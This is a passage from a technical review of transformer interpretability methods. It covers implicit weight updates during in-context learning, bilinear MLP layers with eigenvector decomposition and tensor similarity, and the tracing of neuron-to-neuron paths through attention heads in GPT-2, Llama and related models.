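### Is the model learning?

Dherin and colleagues describe the weight changes as a learning process that runs while the model processes its prompt. The identity alone doesn't support this, because it holds for any shift d. Whether the shift comes from examples in the prompt, an irrelevant sentence or random noise, some rank-one matrix has the same effect.

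This is especially clear in Innocenti and Achour's version, which compares every position in the text with the final token processed alone. The change to the weights therefore makes the layer produce a different token's output when given the final token. The formula represents this difference between tokens in the same way as the effect of context, although we wouldn't usually say that a model has learned something because its input contains a different word.

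The change also depends on the position that uses it. Suppose the same context shifts another position's vector from (1, 1) to (1, 2). The correct output is W(1, 2) = (5, 11), but the modified matrix from the first position gives (4, 9). Each position therefore needs its own new weights, whereas the new weights from ordinary training apply to every later input.

As further support, Dherin and colleagues show that one can write the changes as gradient descent, the usual method for training a network. They add the context one token at a time and define a separate loss for each step:

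W_(i+1) = W_i − η G_i

L_i(W) = the sum of the products of matching entries of G_i and W

Here η is the step size, and G_i is the change that token i + 1 requires, divided by −η. The gradient of L_i is G_i, so each update is a gradient descent step on its own loss. But any sequence of matrices could be described as gradient descent if the losses were chosen afterwards. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge this, and say their result is meaningful because G_i measures how much the next token changes the attention layer's output.

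Their case for a stronger reading rests on other evidence. They show, following earlier work by von Oswald and colleagues, that attention can carry out a real step of gradient descent. The construction uses attention without softmax, followed by a single linear layer. Suppose that the prompt contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), in which y is twice x, and asks for y at x = 3. The model starts with the slope 0.5, so it would predict 1.5 without any examples. For the squared error, a gradient step of size 0.1 changes the slope to

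0.5 − 0.1 × [(0.5 − 2) × 1 + (1 − 4) × 2] = 1.25

and the prediction to 3.75. To get the same result from attention, one can write the query as (3, 0) and give each example the score −0.1 × x × 3. The scores are −0.3 and −0.6, so attention changes the query to

(3, 0) − 0.3 × (1, 2) − 0.6 × (2, 4) = (1.5, −3)

A linear layer with weights 0.5 and −1 then gives 0.75 + 3 = 3.75. In this construction, the implicit change to the weights equals a step that reduces the error on the examples. The construction shows that some settings of the weights make attention learn in this sense, but not that training a language model produces them.

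Dherin and colleagues also compared the implicit weight changes with actual training. They took a transformer trained on linear regression and fine-tuned its MLP weights on the same examples that they placed in the prompt. As they added examples, prompting and fine-tuning reduced the error at a similar rate, and the implicit and trained weight changes pointed in similar directions. We would expect the similar errors, because the model had already learned to solve such problems from examples. The similar directions are better evidence that the implicit changes resemble training, since the identity doesn't guarantee them. But both results concern one simple task, so they may not carry over to language.

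In another experiment, they replaced attention with a recurrent network, which reads the text one token at a time. With attention, each new token changed the implicit weights less and less, but with the recurrent network the changes stayed large and unstable. They suggest that this difference explains why recurrent networks are worse at in-context learning. However, averaging alone would make the changes shrink with attention. If a head attends about equally to n tokens, one more token receives a weight of about 1/(n + 1), so it can't change the average much when n is large, whether or not the model is learning.

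The most direct test is whether a single change to the weights can replace a context at many positions. Dherin and colleagues call such a change a thought patch. They computed the exact weight changes for up to 100 queries, found the one matrix that best reproduced them all, and applied it to 100 new queries in a one-layer transformer. As they fitted the matrix to more queries, its error on new queries came close to its error on the fitted queries, and the patched model's output approached that of the model with the context.

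The number of queries matters because a matrix can fit a few of them perfectly without generalizing. In the two-dimensional example, the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (2, 2) gives the correct output for both positions. If the context also shifts (0, 1) to (0, 2), the correct output is (4, 8), but this matrix gives (3, 6).

The thought patch comes closer to learning than the exact identity does, because it works on inputs that were not used to compute it. But linear regression is a favourable case, since a model needs only a single set of coefficients from the examples. The effect of a long document on a language model may be much harder to summarise in one matrix, and Dherin and colleagues expect that, in general, no fixed change can represent a context exactly.

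Researchers have also used the identity to explain methods for editing models. Dherin and colleagues point out that ROME, a method for rewriting facts in a model, also makes a rank-one change. They suggest that such methods act on the mechanism that adapts the model to its prompt. *Transmuting prompts into weights* extends this idea to deep models and offers it as a theoretical basis for steering vectors and weight edits. The shared form is weak evidence for a shared mechanism, because a rank-one change is the simplest way to make a matrix send one given vector to a new output. Unlike the effect of a prompt, a ROME edit also stays in the model and affects later inputs.

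The identity is simpler for a single neuron with read vector r. A context that shifts the MLP layer's input by d shifts the neuron's pre-activation by r · d. In the example, the first neuron has the read vector (1, 2), so the context raises its pre-activation by 2. If normalisation is held fixed and the position's own vector enters the attention layer unchanged, d is the sum of the changes that the context makes to the heads' outputs, so one can calculate each head's contribution to r · d. Calculating r · d, like calculating U, requires the MLP layer's input both with and without the context, but r · d describes the effect without attributing it to the weights.

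## Analysing bilinear layers, where the activation function is a product

An analyst who wants to treat an ordinary MLP layer as a matrix has to run the model first, because the gates depend on the input. A bilinear layer avoids this by having no activation function. It is a SwiGLU layer without the SiLU:

m(X) = (X W_gate ⊙ X W_in) W_out

A hidden unit writes (x · g)(x · r) w. Multiplying the two dot products makes the layer nonlinear, since doubling x quadruples the output. This growth also prevents an exact conversion to softmax heads, as it does for SwiGLU. But unlike in SwiGLU, each output is a polynomial in the entries of x, with the same coefficients for every text.

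### A fixed table of interactions

To find the coefficients, multiply out the two readings and add up the hidden units j:

m(x)_k = Σ_a Σ_b B_abk x_a x_b, with B_abk = Σ_j g_ja r_jb w_jk

B is a third-order tensor, an array with three indices. Each entry gives the effect of one pair of input coordinates on one output coordinate. If the layer has biases, a constant coordinate in x accounts for them, and its products with the other coordinates give the linear terms.

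With 512 dimensions and 2,048 hidden units, the full array B has 134 million entries, which come from only 3.1 million weights. Analysts therefore store the weights and compute only the parts of B they need.

Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, argued that bilinear layers are easier to understand because they combine features only in pairs. A neuron's gate in a bilinear layer is x · g. This is linear in x, so each feature in x contributes to the gate separately, whereas finding the gate in an ordinary layer requires evaluating the activation function.

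For example, suppose three features contribute 1, 1 and −1 to a ReLU neuron's pre-activation. Individually, they give outputs of 1, 1 and 0. The first two together give 2, and either of them with the third gives 0. From these outputs, one would infer that the first two don't interact and that the third takes 1 away from each. That predicts an output of 0 for all three together, but the actual output is 1. A bilinear unit with g = r squares the pre-activation, so its outputs are 1 for each feature alone and 4, 0 and 0 for the pairs. The same calculation then correctly predicts 1 for all three.

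### Attention scores are products too

An attention score has the same form. If q_c and k_c are the columns of W_Q and W_K, then

x_i W_QK x_jᵀ = Σ_c (x_i · q_c)(x_j · k_c) / √d_head

W_QK is therefore a table of interactions between pairs of coordinates, like one slice of B. In an attention score, the two coordinates in each pair come from vectors at two positions, whereas in a bilinear unit both come from the same vector.

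An analyst can replace B_abk and B_bak in a bilinear layer by their average without changing the output, because x_a x_b equals x_b x_a. The same step would change a head's attention weights. In the first worked example, W_QK had ln 3 in its lower-left corner, and position 2 gave position 1 a weight of 0.75. Averaging W_QK with its transpose would halve the score and lower the weight to 0.63.

Softmax is where the parallel breaks. In a bilinear layer, the product of readings directly multiplies a fixed write vector. A head first applies softmax to its scores, so its output isn't a polynomial. Without softmax, the head would add

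Σ_j (x_i W_QK x_jᵀ) x_j W_OV

which is a polynomial of degree three with fixed coefficients. The common algebra thus covers a head up to its scores, and again from its attention pattern to its output, but not the step in between. *TensorLens* (2026) does write a whole softmax transformer as a high-order tensor. However, that tensor depends on the input, like Golden's frozen matrices, so one can't compute it from the weights alone.

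### Extending path expansion to the MLP layer

Elhage and colleagues had to leave MLP layers out of their path expansion, but Sharkey showed that bilinear layers fit into it. In a one-layer transformer, the MLP layer's input is the original stream plus the output of each head, so each of a unit's two readings is a sum with one term for the direct path and one for each head. With H heads, the product of the two readings has (H + 1)² terms, each pairing one path into g with one path into r.

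In the first worked example, position 2 began as (0, 1) and the head added (3, 0). Take a bilinear unit with g = (1, 0) and r = (0, 1). Its activation is

(0 + 3)(1 + 0) = 3

The first number in each bracket comes from the direct path and the second from the head. Of the four products, only 3 × 1 is nonzero, so the whole activation comes from combining information the head moved to this position with information already there.

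Elhage and colleagues' toy model made errors like "keep … in bay" because it had no table relating all three words. In a bilinear layer, a term that pairs a head's path with the direct path can fix such errors, because it relates the attended token, the current token and the next token. For example, one unit can read "keep" through the head and "in" directly, then write "mind". An ordinary MLP layer can learn the same rule, but multiplying its weights doesn't produce the table.

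Sharkey's expansion keeps each head's softmax attention pattern as a separate factor. One can read the weights in each term without data, but the term's size on a given text depends on the pattern. The note contains no experiments, and it leaves models with two or more layers as "lengthy exercises for the reader".

### Finding the eigenvectors

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, turned the tensor form into a practical method:

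1. Choose an output direction u, such as the column of the unembedding matrix for one word or one image class.
2. Weight each hidden unit by how strongly it writes along u, and add up the results in one matrix, Q = Σ_j (w_j · u) g_j r_jᵀ. The layer's output along u is then x Q xᵀ.
3. Average Q with its transpose, which makes it symmetric and leaves the output unchanged.
4. Compute the eigenvectors v_i and eigenvalues λ_i of Q. For a symmetric matrix, the eigenvalues are real and one can choose eigenvectors of length one at right angles to each other.
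5. Sort the eigenvectors by the size of their eigenvalues, ignoring the sign, and inspect the largest.

The output along u is now

x Q xᵀ = Σ_i λ_i (x · v_i)²

This is exact. Instead of d² interactions between coordinates, there are at most d squares, and the eigenvectors don't interact with each other.

The simplest interesting case is a layer whose output along u is x₁x₂. One unit with g = (1, 0), r = (0, 1) and w · u = 1 computes it. Q has a 1 in its upper-right corner and zeros elsewhere. Averaging Q with its transpose gives the matrix with rows (0, ½) and (½, 0), which has eigenvalues ½ and −½ with eigenvectors v₁ = (1, 1)/√2 and v₂ = (1, −1)/√2. The table shows each eigenvector's contribution to the output for a few inputs.

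| Input | ½ (x · v₁)² | −½ (x · v₂)² | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 4 | −1 | 3 |
| (3, 0) | 2.25 | −2.25 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| (3, −1) | 1 | −4 | −3 |
| (−3, −1) | 4 | −1 | 3 |

If only one coordinate is active, the two contributions cancel, so the pair of eigenvectors works like an AND gate for positive inputs. The last row shows that, as a side effect of squaring, an eigenvector responds equally to a pattern and to its negative.

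Two units can together compute the same function as the single unit above. The first has g = r = (1, 1) and w · u = ¼, and the second has g = r = (1, −1) and w · u = −¼. Neither resembles the single unit, but the symmetric matrix is identical. The method thus describes what the layer computes along u, regardless of which neurons compute it.

### Eigenvectors in image classifiers

Pearce and colleagues first trained classifiers with one bilinear layer on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on a similar set of clothing images. They used the unembedding direction of each class as u and displayed the eigenvectors as images. For the digit 5, the two eigenvectors with the largest positive eigenvalues matched the horizontal top stroke at different heights, and the next two matched the bottom of the digit. Eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues mostly matched shapes that count against a 5. For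 clothing, the eigenvectors matched edges, such as the gap between trouser legs.

In an earlier workshop paper, *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) kept only ten of the 300 eigenvectors for each digit, and accuracy fell by less than one per cent. The largest eigenvectors were also similar across separately trained models of the same size, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9.

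Pearce and colleagues tested the method on a puzzle with a known answer, taken from an interpretability challenge. A classifier had to detect whether an image resembled either one particular "1" or its photographic negative. They trained a bilinear model on this task and found one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector looked like the target. The task suits the method unusually well, because squaring makes an eigenvector respond equally to a pattern and its negative. The method also didn't apply to the challenge's original network, which wasn't bilinear.

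The eigenvectors also revealed overfitting. Models trained without added noise relied on rarely active pixels at the edge of the image. The researchers built masks that exploited these pixels, using only the model's weights. These masks made the model misclassify digits more often than randomly rearranged masks did.

### Eigenvectors in language models

In deep language models, the unembedding directions are less useful for the middle layers, so Pearce and colleagues took their output directions from sparse autoencoders. In one hand-picked example, from layer 4 of a six-layer model trained on simple stories, a feature activates on words like "not" and promotes positive words such as "good" and "safe".

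The feature's symmetric matrix has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, much like the x₁x₂ example. A feature for negative sentiment activates both eigenvectors about equally, so their contributions cancel. If a negation is also present, the positive eigenvector dominates and the model promotes positive words. An approximation from these two eigenvectors correlated at 0.66 with the feature's real activation, and at 0.76 on inputs that activated the feature.

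Other features gave similar results. In three models with up to 335 million parameters, one eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65 on inputs that activated the feature. With two eigenvectors, the correlation exceeded 0.75 for most features. This is impressive for so few directions, but a correlation of 0.75 accounts for only 56 per cent of the variance.

These figures also depend on the autoencoder. When the researchers trained one for 16 times as long, the average correlation with two eigenvectors rose from 0.17 to 0.59, although its reconstruction error hardly improved. The low rank therefore depends partly on the chosen output directions. Since an autoencoder learns its directions from data, the analysis of a deep model isn't fully data-free, which Pearce and colleagues acknowledge. They also point out that an eigenvector can have more than one meaning. In the workshop paper,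 one eigenvector for the digit 1 combined two slants, one in its positive part and one in its negative part.

### How much performance bilinear layers give up

The table gives the losses Pearce and colleagues measured for story models with about 30 million parameters. ReGLU is SwiGLU with a ReLU in place of the SiLU.

| Comparison | Bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same amount of data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
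| Same training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

When both models were trained on the same data, SwiGLU's loss was 0.016 nats lower than the bilinear model's, so it gave the correct tokens about 1.6 per cent more probability. It reached the bilinear model's final loss with 6 per cent less data. With the same training time, the difference almost disappeared, but this comparison depends on how efficiently the code runs each layer.

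Riggs (2026), in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, trained larger language models, with about 500 million parameters, and also found almost no difference in performance between bilinear and SwiGLU layers. These models are small by current standards, so the size of the gap in leading models is still unknown.

### Models trained with other activation functions

Most deployed models use SwiGLU, which has no such tensor. Pearce and colleagues found a way to obtain a bilinear layer with less compute than training from scratch, though a later survey, *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), concludes that training from scratch is required. They lower β from 1 to 0 in the function z σ(βz), which is SiLU at β = 1 and z/2 at β = 0. The output weights can absorb the factor of one half.

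Lowering the SiLU's β from 1 to 0 over 120 million tokens of further training converted TinyLlama, a SwiGLU model with 1.1 billion parameters, into a bilinear model. After another 280 million tokens, its loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy that had the same extra training but kept its SiLU. The conversion took little compute compared with the original training, which used 3 trillion tokens. But it changes the model, so a circuit in the converted version may not exist in the original.

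In *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, Belrose and Rigg (2025) approximate a trained layer with a quadratic function, without changing the layer itself. They derive formulas for the quadratic with the smallest average squared error, assuming normally distributed inputs. The formulas cover plain and gated layers, and one can then apply the eigenvector method to the quadratic.

Applying the method to a ReLU neuron whose pre-activation z has mean 0 and variance 1 gives

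ReLU(z) ≈ 0.199 + 0.5z + 0.199z²

The approximation accounts for 97 per cent of the variance. At z = 2 it gives 1.997, close to the true value of 2, but at z = −4, where the neuron is off, it gives 1.39. An approximation that fits well on average can therefore be badly wrong on rare inputs.

Belrose and Rigg used quadratics to approximate a ReLU classifier for MNIST. The quadratics explained over 95 per cent of the variance in the classifier's outputs on artificial inputs that imitate the digits' means and correlations. MNIST suits their assumption unusually well, and they didn't test the method on a language model.

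### Stacking bilinear layers

A second bilinear layer multiplies outputs that are already quadratic, so the result has degree four. With L layers, the degree can reach 2^L. The eigenvector method can be repeated backwards through the layers, using each eigenvector of the later layer as an output direction for the earlier one. However, the number of eigenvectors grows exponentially with the number of layers. With 300 dimensions, a two-layer model has up to 300 × 300 = 90,000 first-layer eigenvectors for each digit.

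*Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis et al., 2025) avoids this growth by analysing the stack as a whole. Its algorithm finds the directions at each layer that matter most to the entire network's function, without writing out the full polynomial. In a three-layer classifier for photographs of house numbers, removing about 70 per cent of the dimensions left accuracy unchanged, and removing about 90 per cent lowered it slightly.

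The classifier's polynomial could have reached degree eight, but its first two layers behaved almost linearly. Products with the constant coordinate made up about 90 per cent of the size of their interaction matrices. Analysing each layer separately missed much of this structure. At the input to the second bilinear layer, for example, it suggested about 166 important dimensions, whereas analysing the whole network suggested 3.3.

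Dooms and colleagues report that their bilinear classifiers, with one to four layers, scored a modest 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points below ReLU networks of the same depth. They nonetheless claim accuracy equal to that of standard networks.

### Replacing softmax as well

Making a whole transformer polynomial also requires replacing softmax. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Riggs, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) uses bilinear attention. Each head computes two scores for every pair of positions, from two separate query-key matrices, and uses their product as the attention weight. Scores of 2 and −3 give a weight of −6, so weights can be negative. The weights also need not sum to one, so adding a position leaves the other weights unchanged, as in an MLP layer.

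The head multiplies two scores, each of degree two, by a value of degree one, so its output has degree five. A block with bilinear attention followed by a bilinear MLP layer can multiply the degree by ten. After twelve blocks, the degree could be 10¹², and nobody can inspect such a polynomial term by term.

Bilinear attention also limits the rank of the attention pattern. The elementwise product of two score matrices has rank at most d_head², or 16,384 if d_head is 128, while a softmax pattern can have rank up to the number of positions. This limit matters mainly for very long texts.

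Riggs compared the attention types in the same 500-million-parameter experiment. A model with bilinear attention and bilinear MLP layers needed about 4 per cent more data than a conventional one to reach the same loss, although it had about 10 per cent more parameters. Smaller versions did much worse, which Riggs attributes to training settings tuned for softmax at that size. Allowing for such problems, Riggs estimates that the design is between 15 per cent worse and 10 per cent better than softmax attention. The models normalised their queries and keys, so they weren't entirely polynomial.

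Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use the polynomial form to compare networks without running them. Their measure, tensor similarity, is the cosine similarity between the tensors of two models after symmetrising the inputs. The one-unit and two-unit layers that compute x₁x₂ have a similarity of 1, although their weight matrices have different shapes.

In their clearest test, they trained a one-layer classifier on house numbers, then added images with a small black patch and the label 9. The model learned to call 96 per cent of patched images a 9, while its accuracy on ordinary images stayed at 81 per cent. For each similarity measure, they calculated how much more similar models were when they came from the same side of this change than when they came from opposite sides. The difference was 0.09 for outputs on ordinary images, 0.15 for a direct comparison of the weights and 0.24 for tensor similarity.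 For the part of the tensor that produces the score for 9, it was 0.43. Outputs on patched images gave a larger difference, 0.62, but that measure requires knowing about the patch.

They also applied the measure to a two-layer language model with bilinear attention and no MLP layers. The measure showed sharp transitions during training that comparisons of outputs and weights blurred. They had no known answer to check these transitions against.

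For one layer, the similarity is 1 exactly when the two functions are the same up to a positive factor. Stacked layers can compute the same function and still score below 1, because the method symmetrises each layer separately. Suppose two networks compute x₁²x₂², one as x₁² times x₂² and the other as the square of x₁x₂. The layer-by-layer formulas for bilinear MLPs give them a similarity of 0. This example follows from the formulas and is not a published result. A low score between deep models can therefore reflect a different order of multiplication rather than a different function.

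## Tracing a computation through heads and neurons

Most deployed models aren't bilinear, so an analyst can't multiply their weights across an MLP layer. But between the activation functions of two MLP layers, a model only adds vectors and multiplies them by matrices, provided that the attention patterns and normalisation divisors stay fixed. An analyst can therefore calculate how strongly one neuron affects a later one, even when a head carries the signal from one position to another.

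### From one neuron to another

Suppose neuron i has activation a at position p, so it adds a w_i to the stream there. A later neuron j at the same position reads the stream with r_j. The direct effect on its pre-activation is

a (w_i · r_j)

If neuron j is at a later position q, the signal has to pass through attention. A head that gives position p the weight A_qp adds a A_qp w_i W_OV to the stream at q, so the effect on neuron j is

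a A_qp (w_i W_OV r_j)

For example, let w_i = (1, 0) and r_j = (0, 3), let W_OV have rows (0, 2) and (0, 0), and let the attention weight be 0.5. W_OV turns w_i into (0, 2), whose dot product with r_j is 6. The attention weight halves this to 3, so each unit of activation in neuron i adds 3 to neuron j's pre-activation. The dot product w_i · r_j is zero, so comparing only the two neurons' vectors would miss the connection.

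Elhage and colleagues call the products of one layer's output weights and a later layer's input weights virtual weights, because they act like connections between layers that aren't directly connected. A chain can also start from tokens. In a one-layer model, W_E r_j lists how strongly each vocabulary entry drives neuron j as the current token, and W_E W_OV r_j lists the same for tokens that the head attends to. The neuron therefore has separate weights for each head, which the paper compares to the separate weights that a neuron in a convolutional network has for each relative position.

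GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons each, which gives about 620 million direct pairs of neurons and about 32 billion chains that pass through exactly one head, so an analyst needs a way to choose among them.

### From a table of weights to a tested path

A reasonable procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a basis whose directions mean something, such as tokens or neurons, for both ends of the chain.
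2. Multiply the weights in between to form the chain.
3. Rank the entries, taking into account how active each unit is.
4. Compare the largest entries with those that random weights would give.
5. Intervene on the model and check whether the effect has the predicted size.

The first step follows advice from Christopher Olah, one of Elhage's co-authors. Soon after their paper appeared, the LessWrong post *Mechanistic Interpretability for the MLP Layers* linked to a video about extending the paper's approach to MLP layers. In a reply, Olah recommended "pushing linearization back until you hit a privileged basis", meaning an earlier MLP layer or the input tokens, instead of stopping at the residual stream. A privileged basis is a set of directions that the architecture singles out, such as the neurons of an MLP layer, and the residual stream doesn't have one.

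Olah added that one can always do this, and that freezing the gates of a ReLU layer would let an analyst go back further. He doubted that this would help much, because the analyst would then have to explain the frozen gates. An MLP layer has far more gates than an attention layer has patterns, and explaining them would already require a theory of the neurons.

A privileged basis isn't always meaningful, since many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Any description of the chain between the two neurons should therefore have support from the texts that activate them.

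Ranking by weights alone can be misleading. Suppose three earlier neurons feed the same later one:

| Earlier neuron | Weight product | Standard deviation of activation | Size of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |

Neuron A has the largest weight product, but its activation never changes, so it isn't the reason the later neuron responds to one text and not another. Neuron C matters most despite its small weight product. For a chain through a head, the attention weight also has to be large on the texts where the earlier neuron is active.

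With so many products, some will be large by chance. Random vectors in GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional stream have cosines with a standard deviation of about 0.036. A neuron in the last layer has 33,792 neurons in earlier layers, and the largest cosine with that many random vectors would be around 0.15. Among all 620 million pairs, the largest would be around 0.22. Trained vectors also tend to share some directions, so a stricter test compares the chain with others made by randomly pairing real write and read vectors.

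### Heads that activate next-token neurons

In an early study, *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) examined the last step, from a head to a neuron. They selected neurons whose write vectors closely matched the embedding of one token, taking 40 from each of the last five layers of GPT-2 Large. They ran 10,000 prompts through the model and, for each neuron, kept the 20 that activated it most. For each of these prompts, they took the dot product of every head's output with the neuron's read vector, and counted a head as active if its score was more than two standard deviations above the mean.

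Some heads were active only in certain contexts. One head activated the "as" neuron after phrases like "as early" and "as high", but not after "such". Another activated the "number" neuron for rankings, as in "debuted at number one", and a different head activated it for identification numbers, as in "passport number". This method connects a head to a word it helps predict, while an attention pattern shows only which positions the head attends to.

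The researchers tested such descriptions by having GPT-4 write an explanation for each head and then use it to predict whether the head would be active on ten new prompts. The average score in GPT-2 Large was 0.575, compared with about 0.5 for random guessing, so most explanations were weak. GPT-4 also failed to recognise heads that respond to repeated phrases, as induction heads do.

In all three sizes of GPT-2, switching off a head lowered the probability of the neuron's token more on prompts where the head was active than on prompts where it was inactive. The difference was highly significant, but the drop was small. Neo and colleagues suggest that other heads perform the same function or compensate when one is removed. An ablation can therefore underestimate the importance of a path that the model normally uses.

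### Splitting a head into smaller units

The same chain can pass through part of a head. Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, treat each value coordinate of a head as an attention neuron. Its read vector v_k is a column of W_V, and its write vector o_k is a row of W_O. At position q, the head adds

Σ_k [Σ_p A_qp (x_p · v_k)] o_k

The number in square brackets is the unit's activation. Unlike an MLP neuron, the unit has no activation function and averages its reading over positions. The head in the worked example has a single unit if we take v = (2, 0) and o = (0, 1). Neuron i gives this unit an activation of 0.5 × 2 = 1, and neuron j reads the unit's output as 3.

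The researchers used these units to look for stored knowledge in GPT-2 Large and Llama-7B, with questions whose answers were languages, capitals, countries, colours, numbers or months. They scored each unit by how much adding its output to the stream raised the log-probability of the correct answer, and called the high-scoring units value neurons. To find the query neurons that activate them, they took the dot products of earlier write vectors with the value neurons' read vectors, weighting by attention where a head carried the signal.

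In both models, the main route ran from MLP neurons in the early and middle layers, through attention units in the later-middle layers, to MLP neurons near the end. In Llama-7B, the top tokens for one unit in a layer-23 head included "German", "Greek" and "Dutch". Most query neurons had no readable list of top tokens, as one would expect if they act through later units instead of directly on the output.

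Setting 200 attention units and 100 MLP neurons to zero for each question lowered the correct answer's probability by more than 99 per cent. Setting 1,000 query neurons to zero lowered it by 95 per cent in both models, compared with about 1 per cent for 1,000 random neurons. Random neurons are a weak baseline because many are barely active. The researchers also chose the units separately for each question, using its correct answer. Comparing the chosen units with equally active neurons from the same layers would show more clearly whether the method finds a specific path.

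The choice of attention units is also more arbitrary than the choice of MLP neurons. A head's output depends on W_V and W_O only through their product, so the same head can be split into units in many ways. For instance, a head that copies two coordinates can have units that read and write (1, 0) and (0, 1), or units that read (1, 1) and (1, −1) and write half of the same vectors. The architecture doesn't favour particular coordinates, though training may. The whole head's effect on a neuron is the same for either choice, so conclusions about that effect are safer.

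Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025), in *NEAT*, repeat Yu and Ananiadou's definition of attention neurons but switch off only MLP neurons in their own experiments. To find neurons for a general concept without repeating the search for every sentence, they averaged GPT-2 Large's final vectors over 2,000 hateful comments, fed the average back in as if it were a token embedding, and ranked neurons by their effect on hate-related words. This assumes that the model's first layer can use a vector produced by its last.

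After Kavuri and colleagues switched off their top ten neurons, the average probability of the correct last word in ten hateful sentences fell to about 0.000005. When they instead switched off ten neurons chosen by Yu and Ananiadou's method, it was 0.1. They take this as a sign that their neurons represent hate speech. But with their neurons off, the correct word ranked around 15,000th in a vocabulary of about 50,000, which could also mean the model had stopped working properly. They don't report the same test on ordinary text.

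Their results on gender are more specific. Switching off eleven "male" neurons lowered the accuracy of gender predictions from 98 to 5 per cent for men's biographies and raised it from 95 to 99 per cent for women's. Because they selected the neurons by their effect on words like "he" and "father", the result may show only that the neurons promote those words, not that they represent gender more generally.

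### How many inputs a neuron depends on

These studies start from a particular word or concept. In *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, Knittel and Pfister (2026) instead asked how many earlier units are needed to determine the activation of any MLP neuron. They studied four sizes of GPT-2, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has gated MLP layers.

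For each neuron j, they ranked all earlier MLP neurons and attention units s by

(w_s · r_j)² × Var(a_s / Z)

where a_s is the unit's activation and Z is the normalisation divisor. This is the variance of the unit's contribution to neuron j, and its square root corresponds to the last column of the table above. They kept the highest-ranked units and the token embedding, and replaced every other activation with its average over a text sample. They then compared neuron j's new pre-activation with the original.

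Keeping 5 per cent of earlier units was usually enough to tell when a neuron was active. In most layers, the area under the ROC curve was above 0.9, meaning that a randomly chosen active case had a higher patched pre-activation than a randomly chosen inactive one more than 90 per cent of the time. Keeping a random 25 per cent gave an area of only about 0.7 to 0.86 in each model's middle layer. First-layer neurons depended mostly on the token embedding, and keeping just 1 per cent of earlier units reduced accuracy only slightly.

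Five per cent of earlier units is still nearly 19,000 by the last layer of GPT-2 XL, and about 2,100 in GPT-2 small. Fewer matter for a particular text, because most are inactive at any one time. When the researchers also averaged out all but the most active 5 per cent of neurons in each earlier layer, the results hardly changed. They estimate that if a neuron depends on 10 per cent of earlier neurons and 5 per cent of those are active, about 0.5 per cent contribute to any one activation.

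In three of the GPT-2 models, ranking by weight product alone did almost as well as ranking by the full score. In GPT-2 medium and Qwen, the ranking needed the activation variances too. Ranking by variance alone did much worse in every model, so most of the information specific to a neuron comes from its weight products.

The restrictions might change each neuron's activation only slightly, but these small errors could add up and damage the model's predictions. Knittel and Pfister tested this by applying the restrictions to all neurons in all layers at once. Moderate restrictions barely changed perplexity. The advantage over a ranking that ignored the target neuron began to shrink when they kept between 5 and 10 per cent of units in the two smaller GPT-2 models, about 15 per cent in the two larger ones, and between 15 and 25 per cent in Qwen. In Qwen, they had to restrict both readings of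 each gated unit.

The study shows that a small share of inputs is sufficient, but not that those inputs are necessary or that no smaller set would suffice. Its traces also stop at the attention units. A large contribution from one of these units shows that information arrived through attention, but not which earlier position or neuron supplied it. Finding the source requires tracing further back through W_V and the attention pattern.

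### Showing an MLP layer's effect in an attention map

A chain can also end at a position's whole output vector instead of a single neuron. *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (2023) builds on work by Kobayashi and colleagues, which measured how much position j contributes to position i by the length of the vector that j supplies to i. Unlike the attention weight, this length reflects what the head moves, and the measure can also include the skip connection. The 2023 paper extends these maps of contributions between positions to the MLP layer and the normalisation steps, to show how the map changes after each component.

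An MLP layer doesn't mix positions, so it may seem odd to show it in a map between positions. But its input already contains vectors from several positions, and it can enlarge some and shrink others. The toy block from the start of the report shows how. At position 2, the stream before the MLP layer was (3, 1), made up of (3, 0) from position 1 and (0, 1) from position 2 itself. Freezing the SiLU gates, which is a simple illustration and not the paper's own procedure, gives one matrix for the MLP layer and its skip connection:

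| Source | Vector before the MLP layer | Length | Vector after | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | (3, 0) | 3 | (2.193, 2.642) | 3.43 |
| Position 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | (0.538, 0.119) | 0.55 |

After the MLP layer, the two vectors add up to (2.731, 2.762), the block's actual output. Position 1's share of the total length rises from 75 to 86 per cent, although the layer moves nothing between positions.

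Like Golden's frozen matrices, such a map doesn't predict what the output would be without one of the sources. If position 1 contributed nothing, the output would be (1.762, 0.731) instead of the (0.538, 0.119) in the table. Lengths also don't reflect direction, so two sources that cancel each other can both appear important.

### Sparse replacement layers

All of these traces are hard to read when neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers often trace transcoder features instead. These features also have read and write vectors, so both chain formulas apply unchanged. A typical transcoder feature has only one read vector, even if it replaces part of a SwiGLU layer.

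In their 2025 circuit-tracing work, Anthropic researchers used this form to trace a model's computation on one prompt at a time. They replaced the MLP layers with transcoders whose features could write to every later MLP layer, took the attention patterns and normalisation divisors from the original model's run, and added error terms for whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce.

With these held fixed, the contributions to a feature add up exactly to its pre-activation. Suppose feature i has activation 2 and contributes 6 to feature j through the head in the worked example. If the current token contributes 1.5, the error terms −0.5 and the bias −4, feature j has a pre-activation of 3. In a graph of the computation, the contribution of 6 becomes an arrow from feature i to feature j. Nobody knows what the error terms represent, so a graph in which they are large explains little.

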